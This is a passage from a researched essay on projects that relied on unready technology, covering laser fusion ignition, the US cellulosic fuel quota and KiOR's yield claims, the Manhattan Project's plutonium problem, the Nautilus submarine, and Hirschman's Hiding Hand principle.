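Livermore's early neutron results made its researchers optimistic. By 1976 they had switched to a method called indirect drive, in which the laser heats the inside of a small gold can, and X-rays from its walls compress the capsule. The first experiments gave the yields the team had predicted, but those targets did not need high compression, so the experiments didn't test the part that later failed.

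Physics Today (1978) described Nova as a 200 to 300-kilojoule laser due in 1984, and slides published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2021) list its original aim as "ignition and gain". The Shiva results showed that Nova needed light of a shorter wavelength, which produces fewer fast electrons. The original budget did not cover converting the light to that wavelength, so a review committee cut half of Nova's 20 beams to pay for it. The conversion also wasted about half the energy, and the new light damaged the glass more easily. Nova ended up with about a tenth of its planned energy.

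In the late 1980s Livermore estimated that ignition would need a 10-megajoule laser costing billions of dollars, more than the government would pay. By 1992 experiments on the Nova laser and better computer models had lowered the energy estimate to between one and two megajoules, and new laser technology had cut the expected cost to about $1 billion. The new energy estimate turned out to be nearly right, although its fall to a level the government could afford was reason for some suspicion. The cost, however, had passed $3 billion by the early 2000s.

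Fusion alone did not justify that money. When Nuckolls, by then Livermore's director, proposed the laser in May 1992, the energy secretary told him he should be ashamed. Later that year Congress voted to suspend nuclear weapon tests. The laboratories then argued that the laser would let them study weapons physics without testing, and the secretary approved the project's first step five days before leaving office.

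### Ignition missed, then reached

Lindl wrote in 1995 that the National Ignition Facility had enough margin to cover the uncertainties in its targets. Nuckolls wrote in 2007 that researchers had designed targets to yield 30 to 100 megajoules. The National Ignition Campaign aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012 but failed. Its best shots released a few kilojoules of fusion energy, roughly a thousandth of what the laser delivered.

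The computer models were less wrong than that comparison suggests. When researchers simulated the shots they had actually fired, the predicted yields were typically about three to ten times too high. An error of that size matters a lot near ignition, because fusion energy heats the hot spot and causes more fusion. A slightly colder or less dense hot spot never starts this process, so the yield collapses instead of falling in proportion to the error.

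The researchers kept firing the laser and changed the design. In one approach, they heated the capsule more at the start, which puffed up the shell and slowed the growth of ripples but also reduced compression. In results announced in early 2014, the fuel released between 1.2 and 1.9 times the energy it had absorbed. But that was still only about 1% of the laser's energy, and Omar Hurricane, who led the team, could not say how long ignition would take, according to Nature's *Laser fusion experiment extracts net energy from fuel*.

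In August 2021 a shot released about 1.3 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Attempts to repeat it released at most about half as much. The researchers then raised the laser's energy by about 8% and made the capsule's shell thicker. On 5 December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05, making it the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser delivered to the target. In April 2025 a shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08.

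Ignition took about 2,000 times the laser energy estimated for break-even in 1972. The comparison is a little unfair, because the estimate covered only absorbed light and applied to a laser that hits the fuel directly, while the National Ignition Facility loses a lot of energy turning light into X-rays. Ignition came 50 years after the paper and ten years after the campaign's deadline.

### Why one programme survived

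In both programmes, small errors in unmeasured quantities had large effects on the result. The fusion researchers could correct those errors because they could change a capsule, fire the laser again and compare the result with the simulation. The spaceplane's engineers could not measure thrust and friction at Mach 15 without flying at that speed, and the programme had no aircraft that could do so. Its managers proposed smaller test flights after 1992, first for $2 billion and then for $400 million, but the Air Force rejected both. The whole X-43 project, by comparison, cost about $185 million.

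The fusion programme kept its sponsor through three lasers that did not reach ignition, because such lasers can still be useful for studying weapons. An aircraft that falls short of orbital speed can't deliver a satellite, and the spaceplane lost its sponsors when the Cold War ended. Neither outcome depended only on how well managers understood the engineering.

The success of laser fusion doesn't show that persistence generally works. If ignition had needed the 10 megajoules that Livermore expected in the late 1980s, the National Ignition Facility would probably never have reached it, and its history would look much like the X-30's. Like other well-known cases, these two can't show how often such predictions fail. Nor can they show whether a more cautious sponsor would have done better, since each programme ran only once. Both were government research, and a company that had to repay a loan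 could not have waited 50 years.

Ignition in 2022 showed that laser fusion is feasible, but the result can be mistaken for a sign that the technology is nearly ready. A power station would need to fire about five or six times a second, and the National Ignition Facility fires at most a few times a day. Lindl calculates that a power station's energy gain multiplied by its laser's efficiency should be about 10. The facility's laser draws roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the 8.6-megajoule shot reached only about 0.03. With a laser that was 10% efficient, the same shot would reach about 0.4, and the capsule would still have to release about 24 times as much energy to reach 10.

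## Cellulosic fuel: a legal quota for an unproven industry

Legislatures can also commit to unready technology by writing it into law. In 2007 the US Congress passed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which required oil refiners and fuel importers to sell growing amounts of fuel made from cellulose, the tough material in wood, straw and corn stalks. The quota rose from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022, or about 53% a year. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the federal appeals judge Stephen Williams (2013) noted that nobody was making such fuel on a commercial scale when Congress set the quota.

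### From straw to fuel

Most American ethanol comes from corn starch, a chain of sugar molecules that enzymes break apart easily. Yeast then turns the sugar into alcohol. Cellulose is also a chain of sugar molecules, but its chains pack tightly into fibres surrounded by lignin, the substance that makes wood stiff.

One way to make fuel from straw uses enzymes. Workers chop the straw and heat it under pressure with steam or acid to open up the fibres, a step called pretreatment. Enzymes then take days to split the cellulose into sugar, and yeast ferments the sugar into alcohol. Pretreatment also releases other sugars that ordinary yeast can't use, so companies need modified strains to ferment them.

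The alternative is to break the wood down with heat. A gasifier heats wood with too little oxygen to burn it completely. This produces carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which a catalyst turns into alcohol or diesel. In pyrolysis, a reactor heats the wood very quickly without oxygen, and the vapours condense into an oil. The oil is acidic and contains a lot of oxygen, so it needs more treatment before it can replace petrol.

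All of these reactions work in a laboratory, and much of the trouble comes from handling the material. A pump can move crude oil, but straw has to go through conveyors, hoppers and screws, where it tangles and blocks the openings. Feeding it into a pressurised vessel is harder still, because the feeder has to push it in without letting steam out. Bales from a field contain sand and stones, which wear away the metal. Tar and ash coat the pipes, and minerals in the plant material can ruin a catalyst. Moisture and dirt vary from one load to the next, while chemists usually test clean, dry, finely ground samples.

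The quantities are also large. A plant that makes 25 million gallons a year and gets 70 gallons from each dry ton of corn stalks needs about 357,000 tons annually. If each bale holds half a ton, workers have to open and clean one about every 45 seconds, day and night. Farmers harvest corn over a few weeks in autumn, so someone also has to store most of a year's supply without letting it rot or catch fire.

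### The quota and the fuel produced

The optimism behind the quota came partly from estimates of how much plant matter the country had. In 2005 the US Departments of Energy and Agriculture estimated that American farms and forests could supply more than a billion tons a year, enough to replace about 30% of the country's petroleum use. In 2006 President Bush set a goal of making ethanol from wood chips and stalks competitive within six years. The supply estimate may have been right, but it did not show that anyone could build a refinery that ran reliably.

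In 2005, Congress required 250 million gallons of cellulosic fuel a year from 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026). In 2007, it raised the 2013 requirement to a billion gallons, though no commercial plant had opened in between. Meeting the 2022 quota would have taken about 640 plants making 25 million gallons each.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme. The table compares the quotas with the amounts the EPA finally required and the amounts companies supplied, in millions of gallons, adjusted to the energy in a gallon of ethanol.

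| Year | Quota in the 2007 law | EPA's final requirement | All fuel counted as cellulosic | Liquid fuel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6 (later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 (struck down in court) | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 | Under 1 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | About 140 | About 2 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 190 | 4 |
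| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 251 | 12 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 | 11 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 414 | 11 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 505 | 2 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 563 | 1 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 663 | 1 |

The quotas add up to almost 72 billion gallons. Companies supplied fewer than 50 million gallons of liquid fuel over the same years, less than a tenth of 1% of that total.

Nearly all the rest was biogas. Microbes in landfills and sewage works give off methane as they break down paper, food and other waste. Operators can clean and compress this gas for buses and lorries that run on natural gas. EPA began counting it as cellulosic fuel in July 2014, and by 2024 it made up about 95% of the total, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025). The decision was reasonable, because much of the waste in a landfill is cellulose, but people already knew how to collect landfill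 gas. The quota mostly gave landfill owners a better price for gas they might otherwise have burned off or used to make electricity, rather than creating the new industry that the total suggests.

### Forecasts that leaned upwards

Congress had allowed for a shortfall. Each year EPA had to predict the next year's production, starting from an estimate by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. If the prediction was below the quota, EPA had to lower the quota to match. Without this rule, refiners would have had to pay a penalty for not buying fuel that didn't exist.

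EPA lowered the quota every year from 2010 to 2022, but at first not by enough. EPA and EIA both predicted 5 million gallons for 2010. For 2011, EIA predicted 3.9 million and EPA 6.6 million. Companies produced nothing in either year. For 2012, EIA predicted 6.9 million and EPA 8.7 million. (These are ordinary gallons, so they differ slightly from the table.)

EIA and EPA looked at the same plants, but EIA assumed that any new commercial plant would run at 25% of its capacity in its first year, while EPA relied on the start-up dates that the owners expected. EIA's rule was a simple outside view, based on how new plants usually perform. It was still too optimistic because it allowed for slow starts but not for plants that never started.

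EPA also explained that it chose higher numbers because it was weighing the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and because a low figure might depress the market. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued. In January 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Congress had asked for a prediction of what would happen, and that EPA's method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". The judges let EPA use information from producers and depart from EIA's estimate, but objected to its deliberately accepting a greater risk of guessing too high than too low.

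Usually nobody can tell whether a high forecast comes from honest optimism or from a wish to help a project along, but EPA said publicly that it wanted to promote the industry. That motive explains only part of its error. EIA wasn't trying to promote the industry, and its forecast for 2011 was still 3.9 million gallons too high, about 60% of EPA's error. Both agencies relied heavily on what the fuel companies told them, which probably explains some of the optimism.

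EPA kept overestimating the supply of liquid cellulosic fuel after the ruling. From 2016 to 2020 it predicted 86 million gallons, and companies supplied 40 million. In its rule for 2018 it started adjusting its estimates for how earlier producers had performed against their expected ranges, which is close to reference class forecasting. Its predictions for 2018 and 2019 still totalled 34 million gallons, while companies supplied 22 million. For biogas, EPA switched to extending the industry's recent growth rate, and its forecast for 2019 was within 1% of the actual figure. That method suits an industry with many working plants and a steady record, which liquid cellulosic fuel lacked.

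### KiOR's yields

KiOR, a company formed in Texas in 2007, planned to turn wood chips into crude oil with heat and a catalyst. Its prospects depended on its yield, the gallons of fuel it got from each dry ton of wood. Wood, wages and equipment cost roughly the same per ton no matter how much fuel the process produces, so halving the yield nearly doubles the cost of a gallon.

The process worked in a laboratory-sized pilot unit and then in a larger demonstration unit. When KiOR sold shares to the public for $150 million in 2011, it told investors that it had raised its yield from about 17 gallons a ton to about 67 in the demonstration unit, and that it was working towards 92. It said that at 67 gallons a ton, a plant using 1,500 tons of wood a day could make fuel for less than $1.80 a gallon without subsidies.

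In September 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares, sued the company and its former chief executive, Fred Cannon. The SEC (2016) alleged that the figure of 67 depended on three assumptions that KiOR had not disclosed:

- KiOR ran its tests with a catalyst that anyone could buy, but it meant to use its own in production. Its own catalyst was still in development and gave lower yields in some tests.
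- It assumed that it would have to replace 0.83% of the catalyst at a time when some internal documents put the rate in the demonstration unit at 7%, more than eight times as much.
- It assumed that it would recover nearly all the fuel that normally escapes with water and gas. Some estimates put that loss at 10% to 30%, and KiOR hadn't finished developing a way to recover it when it went bankrupt.

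Internal documents showed typical yields of 44 to 55 gallons per ton without these assumptions. KiOR's figures imply a cost of about $121 for each ton of wood processed ($1.80 × 67). At that cost, a gallon would cost about $2.20 at a yield of 55 gallons and $2.75 at 44, not counting extra catalyst.

The results were worse at the commercial plant that KiOR built in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2011 and 2012. In July 2013 a witness named Ross calculated that it was getting 22 gallons of oil from a ton, while management was reporting 72, according to a sworn statement quoted in Biofuels Digest's *KiOR* (2016). At 22 gallons, the same rough estimate gives about $5.50 a gallon. Ross described the 22 as a quick calculation, but the SEC also found that the plant never reached 67 gallons a ton. It made just over 890,000 gallons of fuel in total. At the promised yield, that would have taken about 13,000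 tons of wood, or nine days' supply for the 1,500-ton-a-day plant described to investors.

KiOR stopped production at Columbus in December 2013, announced in March 2014 that it was closing the plant, and filed for bankruptcy that November. According to NYU Law's record of the case, Cannon settled with the SEC for a $100,000 penalty, subject to court approval.

It is less clear what KiOR's managers believed. The SEC alleged that Cannon "knew or should have known" about the assumptions, which covers both deception and carelessness. Investors went further in *Berry et al v. Cannon et al*, alleging that executives had knowingly misled them about yields and costs. Lane reports in *The Collapse of KiOR* that Dennis Stamires, a senior KiOR scientist, described a "reckless rush to commercial", and that Paul O'Connor, who had also worked with the company, said nobody in power analysed the pilot plant's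 data. Both spoke after the failure and had reason to distance themselves from it.

The three assumptions were ordinary research goals, and engineers might have reached any one of them. KiOR's managers presented them to investors as if the company had already achieved all three. The managers probably believed in the process and may have thought the goals were nearly within reach, which would explain why they spent the money on a full plant. But overconfidence alone would have given them little reason to leave the assumptions out of the share prospectus. They probably also knew that they would sell fewer shares if they gave the honest figure.

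### Range Fuels, DuPont and POET-DSM

Other companies had trouble with different processes. Range Fuels began building a plant in Georgia in 2007 to gasify wood and make ethanol, with a federal grant and a federally guaranteed loan. It made some methanol and a single batch of ethanol, and closed in early 2011. In Iowa, POET-DSM opened a plant in 2014 that used enzymes on corn cobs, leaves and husks. The company struggled for years with the pretreatment equipment and stopped commercial production around the end of 2019, blaming the EPA for weakening the quota. DuPont opened its own Iowa plant in 2015, designed to make 30 million gallons a year from corn stalks, and gave it up two years later after merging with Dow. The German company Verbio bought the plant and converted it to make biogas.

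### What Congress could have known

The risks of these plants were foreseeable. RAND's 1981 study had already found that plants handling solids averaged only about half of their design capacity. A cellulosic plant also combines several new steps with a raw material that varies from load to load, the worst combination in later figures from Merrow's firm. The timetable added to the difficulty, because producing 100 million gallons in 2010 would have required four full-size plants to be designed, built and working within about three years of the law.

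But those statistics do not predict a shortfall of more than 99%. If companies had built all 640 plants and run them at half capacity, they would have missed the 2022 quota by half. Most of the missing fuel would have come from plants that nobody built, and RAND's database covered only finished plants, so it could not be used to predict how many companies would refuse to build. That refusal is easy to understand, because banks that had seen the first few plants fail had little reason to finance another.

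Congress also probably did not simply think the technology was ready. Williams pointed out that cellulosic fuel was the only fuel whose quota Congress ordered EPA to cut whenever production was going to fall short, perhaps because the industry was so young. The law therefore set an ambitious timetable and provided a way to abandon it, which looks more like a gamble in which Congress had limited its losses than like overconfidence.

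### The case for the quota

Governments sometimes set a standard that no existing product meets in order to make companies invent one, a practice lawyers call technology-forcing. American courts allow it if the agency can name the main steps still to be done and give plausible reasons for thinking the industry can finish them in time. The same appeals court had upheld a strict standard for diesel engines on those grounds in 2002. On the technology-forcing view, an ambitious target can be worth setting even if nobody reaches it, so comparing the 16 billion gallons with the actual figure is the wrong way to judge the quota.

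The cellulosic quota was a weak way to force invention, though. Williams summed up its message to fuel producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The legal duty fell on refiners, who had no special knowledge of cellulose and could do little except buy whatever fuel others managed to make. Diesel engine makers, by contrast, had to meet the diesel standard themselves, and they knew how to build engines.

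Defenders of the quota can reply that inventors need a guaranteed buyer, but the guarantee had limits. In years when EPA lowered the quota, refiners could buy credits from the agency instead of fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, and the price of a credit limited what they would pay for the fuel. But credit prices rose when petrol became cheaper, which gave producers some protection against low oil prices.

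Falling oil prices may have hurt the Iowa plants, which opened while oil was dropping from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. But cheap oil can't explain the earlier failures, because oil cost roughly $90 to $100 a barrel when Range Fuels closed in early 2011 and when KiOR gave up on Columbus in March 2014. The 2008 financial crisis probably did more damage to the first companies, because it made banks reluctant to lend for unproven plants.

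Government policy was also uncertain. The EPA published the 2014 requirement two years after its November 2013 deadline, and published the final figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022 together in July 2022. Anyone deciding whether to invest in a plant during those years could not know how much fuel refiners would have to buy. The Congressional Research Service also lists slow approval of new fuels, limited federal help and slow technical progress among the reasons for the shortfall, but doesn't estimate how much each one mattered.

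Brazil offers a rough comparison because its plants did not depend on the American quota in the same way. GranBio opened a plant there in 2014 to make ethanol from sugar cane straw, but problems with pretreatment, the same step that held up POET-DSM in Iowa, stopped it for long periods. Two plants are weak evidence, but they suggest that the equipment would have caused serious trouble even under a steadier policy.

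### The quota and the technology in 2026

Since 2023 EPA has set the quota itself, and it must choose a figure it does not expect to lower later. It has still had to lower two of the first three, cutting the 2024 requirement from 1.09 billion gallons to 1.01 billion and the 2025 requirement from 1.38 billion to 1.21 billion. EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) requires 1.36 billion gallons for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure is less than a tenth of what Congress wanted for 2022. Refiners have challenged that rule in American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers' *Petition for Review* (2026).

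These recent cuts have little to do with unready technology. Landfills and farms can now produce more biogas than the country's natural gas vehicles can burn, and gas counts towards the quota only if a vehicle uses it. EPA underestimated how soon biogas production would reach that limit.

Liquid cellulosic fuel production has grown a little, from 1 million gallons in 2023 to 43 million in 2024. Most of it is ethanol from the fibre in corn kernels, which existing ethanol plants can make with few changes because the fibre is already ground up with the rest of the corn. This ethanol adds only about 1% to a plant's output. No company has yet sustained production of petrol, diesel or jet fuel from wood or household waste in the United States, and EPA expects none in 2026 or 2027, according to its *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026).

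Raízen, a Brazilian joint venture between Shell and the sugar company Cosan, has come closest to a working industry. It makes ethanol from bagasse, the fibre left over after a mill has crushed sugar cane. The mill has already collected, cleaned and shredded the cane, so Raízen avoids much of the trouble with bales. In 2024 it opened a plant designed to make 82 million litres (about 22 million gallons) a year. It once planned about 20 such plants, which together would produce less than 3% of the American quota for 2022, and has built only a few.

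## Projects that relied on unready technology and succeeded

Congress ordered fuel from an unproven industry and got almost none, but other organisations have taken risks at least as large and succeeded. Nobody can judge how risky it is to rely on unready technology without counting these successes. Two of the best-documented are the American plutonium bomb of 1945 and the Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine.

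### The plutonium gun

A nuclear bomb has to bring enough fuel together before a stray neutron starts the chain reaction. If the reaction starts early, the fuel blows itself apart and releases little energy. When the US opened its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943, the scientists there favoured a gun that would fire one piece of fuel into another. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the first nuclear test, the gun looked simpler and far more certain than the alternatives. They planned one gun bomb for uranium and another, called Thin Man, for plutonium.

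At first, the only plutonium came in a few tiny samples from cyclotrons, machines that make new elements by firing particles at a target. These samples were almost entirely plutonium-239, which seemed suitable for a gun-type bomb. In a reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits on its own and releases neutrons. Los Alamos received its first reactor-made sample in April 1944 from the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Morgan, *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*, 2021). Emilio Segrè's group found that it split spontaneously at about five times the expected rate, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

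If the designers had accepted a 10% chance that a neutron would arrive too early, five times as many neutrons would have raised that chance to about 41%. The much larger reactors under construction at Hanford, in Washington State, would make plutonium with even more of the troublesome isotope. In July 1944 further measurements confirmed Segrè's result, and the laboratory dropped Thin Man, a 17-foot-long weapon for which it had already made bomb cases.

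This was a problem because the project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945 but enough plutonium for several, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021). The alternative to the gun was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, much faster than a gun can bring two pieces together. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been running small implosion experiments since the laboratory's first year, and by early 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann's work had persuaded its leaders to take the idea more seriously. They now reorganised the laboratory around implosion, and on 16 July 1945, about a year after giving up the gun, they successfully tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert.

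X-10 was a pilot plant for Hanford, and the project benefited greatly from having it. Hanford's first plutonium did not reach Los Alamos until February 1945. If the scientists had waited for it, they would have discovered the problem ten months later than they did, about five months before the test.

### Paying for several routes

The project also needed uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and behaves almost identically to the rest in chemical reactions. Engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower weight, and nobody had done that on an industrial scale. The project's leaders dropped one method, spinning the uranium in centrifuges, in 1942. They built plants for three others:

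| Method | How it separates uranium | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Pumps push uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster | $510 million |
| Electromagnetic | Magnets bend a beam of charged atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply | $480 million |
| Thermal diffusion | The lighter atoms drift towards the hot side of a gap between a hot pipe and a cold one | $16 million |

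The three plants cost about $1 billion, more than half of the roughly $1.9 billion the whole project spent by the end of 1945. None could have made enough bomb-grade uranium in time by itself, so engineers ended up having each plant feed the next. By the end of 1946 the government had shut nearly all of the electromagnetic plant because gaseous diffusion was cheaper.

Parallel development means pursuing several solutions to one problem at once. It always wastes money in hindsight, but whether it is worth paying for depends on how much failure would cost. Suppose two methods each have a 60% chance of working, independently of each other. One method alone fails 40% of the time, and both fail 16% of the time. The second method cuts the chance of failure by 24 percentage points, so it pays for itself if it costs less than 24% of the loss from failing. A government at war may justify spending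 almost any amount to avoid failure, but a company that wants one new factory usually can't.

The methods also need to have different weaknesses. Implosion was a useful backup because it was fast enough to work despite the extra neutrons. A second plutonium gun of a slightly different design would probably have failed along with Thin Man.

### A submarine in the desert

In late 1945 Philip Abelson, who had developed the thermal diffusion method, replaced the engine in the plan of an advanced submarine with a nuclear one. Surveys at the Naval Research Laboratory suggested that a concerted effort could put such a submarine into operation in about two years, according to a history of the Nautilus by the U.S. Naval Institute. Serious work did not begin until about 1949 and took more than five years.

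Others expected the nuclear submarine to take far longer. According to *Nuclear Navy*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan (1974), Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, predicted in 1948 that a test reactor would take five years, a reactor aboard a ship ten and nuclear warships fifteen. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who later wrote the editorial on paper reactors, ran the project. In 1949 the Navy asked for a propulsion plant ready to install by 1955, which Rickover interpreted as a complete submarine, ready to leave the shipyard on 1 January 1955.

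Reactor builders normally proved a principle, then built a small prototype, a demonstration plant, and finally a full-size plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Neutrons*, a chapter of the laboratory's history, describes how Rickover skipped most of this. His team built one full-size test plant, Mark I, in the Idaho desert, inside a replica of two sections of the submarine's hull. They surrounded the reactor section with a tank of water 40 feet deep to measure how much radiation the sea would reflect back at the crew.

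The Navy also ordered the submarine's own reactor plant, Mark II, in 1951, before Mark I had run. The Navy's ship designers objected to this concurrency. They wanted to see Mark I work first, which they estimated would delay the submarine until at least September 1956. Rickover was betting that the remaining problems were engineering problems and that no law of nature would prevent the plant from working. If he had been wrong, the Navy would have wasted its work on the ship.

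The schedule that Rickover's team drew up in August 1950 was too optimistic, even for the reactor that worked:

| Plant or ship | Planned completion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I, water-cooled prototype | December 1951 | First chain reaction in March 1953 |
| Nautilus, water-cooled | August 1954 | Went to sea in January 1955 |
| Mark A, sodium-cooled prototype | June 1953 | Ready to run in spring 1955 |
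| Seawolf, sodium-cooled submarine | November 1954 | First sea trials in February 1957, at reduced power |

The team also underestimated the submarine's size. They first pictured a hull 18 feet across, displacing about 2,000 tons, but the reactor and its shielding kept growing, and the finished ship was nearly 30 feet across and displaced more than 3,000 tons. The Army's Future Combat Systems vehicles grew by about the same proportion and exceeded the weight limit their plan depended on. The Nautilus had no such limit, so it only needed a bigger hull.

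Mark I produced its first useful power on 31 May 1953. In late June the engineers planned to run it for 24 hours, but Rickover ordered 100 hours, long enough to cross the Atlantic. At about the sixtieth hour the generators, some instruments and a large pump began to give trouble, but Rickover refused to let the crew stop. The reactor worked throughout, and the faults were in more ordinary machinery.

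### Testing materials early

Rickover's engineers were surprised that nobody could reliably predict how hot water would corrode the steel in a reactor or where it would leave radioactive deposits. They therefore paid for a long series of basic measurements, which many scientists thought beneath them, and irradiated fuel samples in an existing reactor at Hanford.

Rickover's team wanted to build the reactor's core from zirconium, which absorbs few neutrons and, if pure, resists corrosion in hot water. In 1948 the only American company selling the purest form produced about 86 pounds of it, at $135 to $235 a pound. In July 1950 Rickover approved a plant at Bettis, a laboratory that Westinghouse ran for the project, to make 3,000 pounds a month. The plant was working about twelve weeks later.

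The team also abandoned designs that were going badly. One laboratory had proposed to move the control rods, which shut the reactor down, in groups, using gears inside the reactor vessel. By early 1951 the project was falling behind, and the Navy's engineers and Westinghouse's were barely cooperating. Rickover put three engineers from each side in a room, away from their normal work. After ten days they began to talk frankly, and they soon agreed to drop the gears and give each rod its own motor. In late 1952, when Mark I was almost finished, the engineers also had to change the metal in the control rods.

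The foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) describes Rickover's willingness to tear out finished equipment on the mere suspicion of a fault. Such late changes are expensive. By Hewlett and Duncan's figures, the Mark I prototype and the research behind it cost $103.3 million and the Nautilus cost $74.5 million, so nearly 60% of the total was spent learning how to build the ship.

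The Navy could justify the cost of a prototype because it wanted a fleet, whereas a company that wants one plant seldom could. By 1967 the Navy had 107 nuclear submarines at sea, under construction or authorised, so the prototype cost about $1 million per submarine. This figure is rough because later submarines used improved reactors that needed more development.

### The rival reactor

Rickover's team considered gas, water and liquid sodium for carrying heat out of the reactor. They dropped gas in 1950 because the equipment would have been too bulky for a submarine. Water was the main choice, and General Electric was in charge of the backup, liquid sodium.

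Sodium carries heat very well and allows higher temperatures without the high pressure that a water reactor needs. But it becomes highly radioactive inside the reactor and reacts violently with water, and the engineers had to use its heat to boil water. They gave the boiler tubes double walls with mercury in between, so that escaped mercury would reveal any leak.

The sodium prototype ran well at first, and in June 1955 it completed the equivalent of a voyage of more than 2,000 miles at full power. A month later the engineers found mercury in the sodium. In August 1956, steam pipes cracked during a full-power run aboard the Seawolf, the submarine built to use the sodium reactor. By November Rickover had decided to replace the Seawolf's reactor with a water-cooled one, and described sodium plants as "expensive to build, complex to operate" and hard to repair. Building the prototype and the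 Seawolf's reactor plant had cost about $46 million, not counting research.

Rickover ran both projects for the same Navy, with the same shipyard and the same strategy of full-size prototypes, yet the sodium submarine went to sea more than two years late and later had its reactor removed. His methods alone therefore can't explain the success of the Nautilus. Sodium was harder to handle than water, and General Electric resisted Rickover's close supervision, while Westinghouse accepted it. Two projects are too few to separate these causes.

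The backup also offered less protection than it appeared to, because if the water reactor had failed, the Navy would have had to fix the sodium leaks before it had any dependable nuclear submarine.

### What the successes had in common

Both projects had advantages that many of the failed ones lacked. They kept an alternative approach available, whereas the Army had no substitute for its combat vehicles' network. They also tested early. Los Alamos measured reactor-made plutonium as soon as it could get some, and Rickover ran a full-size reactor before his ship was finished. KiOR, by contrast, told investors about yields that assumed a catalyst it had not finished developing. The leaders of both successful projects understood the engineering well enough to recognise bad news, and they could drop a design without asking permission from people who had promised it to voters or shareholders. Their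 budgets could also absorb a great deal of waste.

These are inferences from two famous successes, and people remember such projects because they succeeded. Both also had money that few projects get, one because of a world war and the other because of the Cold War. The American effort to build a nuclear-powered aircraft had two competing reactor designs, ground tests in the same Idaho desert and about $1 billion over 15 years, but the government cancelled it in 1961 before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power. Parallel routes and early tests therefore don't guarantee success, though they may improve the odds.

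The evidence about Rickover also needs some care because he suggested the official history himself, although Hewlett and Duncan had free access to the records and kept control of their conclusions. They judged his approach effective but "incredibly difficult to apply", because it demands so much of the person in charge.

### The Hiding Hand

If Congress, the Army or Rickover had known every difficulty in advance, they might never have started. The economist Albert Hirschman thought such ignorance could be useful. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of 11 projects in poorer countries, he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve problems, and that the two errors roughly cancel out. He called this the "Hiding Hand", because the obstacles are hidden from cautious people, who then start projects they would otherwise refuse. *The Iron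 Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes his description of how they then "attack willy-nilly the unsuspected difficulties" and sometimes succeed.

Hirschman's favourite example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. It depended on local bamboo, which flowered and died soon after the mill opened. The managers had to find other materials, and Hirschman thought the mill ended up with a more varied and secure supply.

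One mechanism Hirschman described, "pseudo-imitation," closely resembles mistaking feasibility for near-readiness. Planners present a project as a simple copy of something that has worked elsewhere, even though it needs a lot of local invention. Hirschman saw this as a crutch that planners could throw away once they had gained confidence.

### A test on 2,062 projects

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested Hirschman's idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, using 2,062 large infrastructure projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. If Hirschman was right, costs would usually exceed their estimates, but benefits would exceed theirs by more. They measured benefits by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a railway. On average, costs were 39% above the estimate and benefits were 10% below.

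Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had both cost and benefit figures for 327 of the projects. In 22% of these, benefits exceeded their forecasts by more than costs did, as Hirschman predicted. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45% more than estimated, but its benefits were 90% above forecast. In the other 78%, the benefits did not make up for the optimism about costs, which Flyvbjerg and Sunstein called the work of a "malevolent" Hiding Hand. They also found no sign that planners' cost estimates had improved over the decades, which counts against the idea that the Hiding Hand is a temporary crutch.

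This is strong evidence that unexpected benefits do not usually pay for unexpected costs, but weaker evidence against the claim that ignorance leads people to start worthwhile projects. Suppose a company expects a plant to cost $100 million and bring in $300 million. An engineer who foresaw all the obstacles but none of the solutions would have predicted a cost of $150 million and an income of $100 million, and the company would not have built the plant. Because nobody foresees the obstacles, the company builds it, solves most of the problems, spends $150 million and earns $250 million. This is a malevolent case under the test, because costs rose and income fell short, yet the company is $100 million better off than if it had not built the plant.

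Nobody records what a well-informed pessimist would have predicted, so the data can't show how often this happens. A company can't rely on it, because the same ignorance would have led it to build the plant even if the problems had been insoluble.

### The replies

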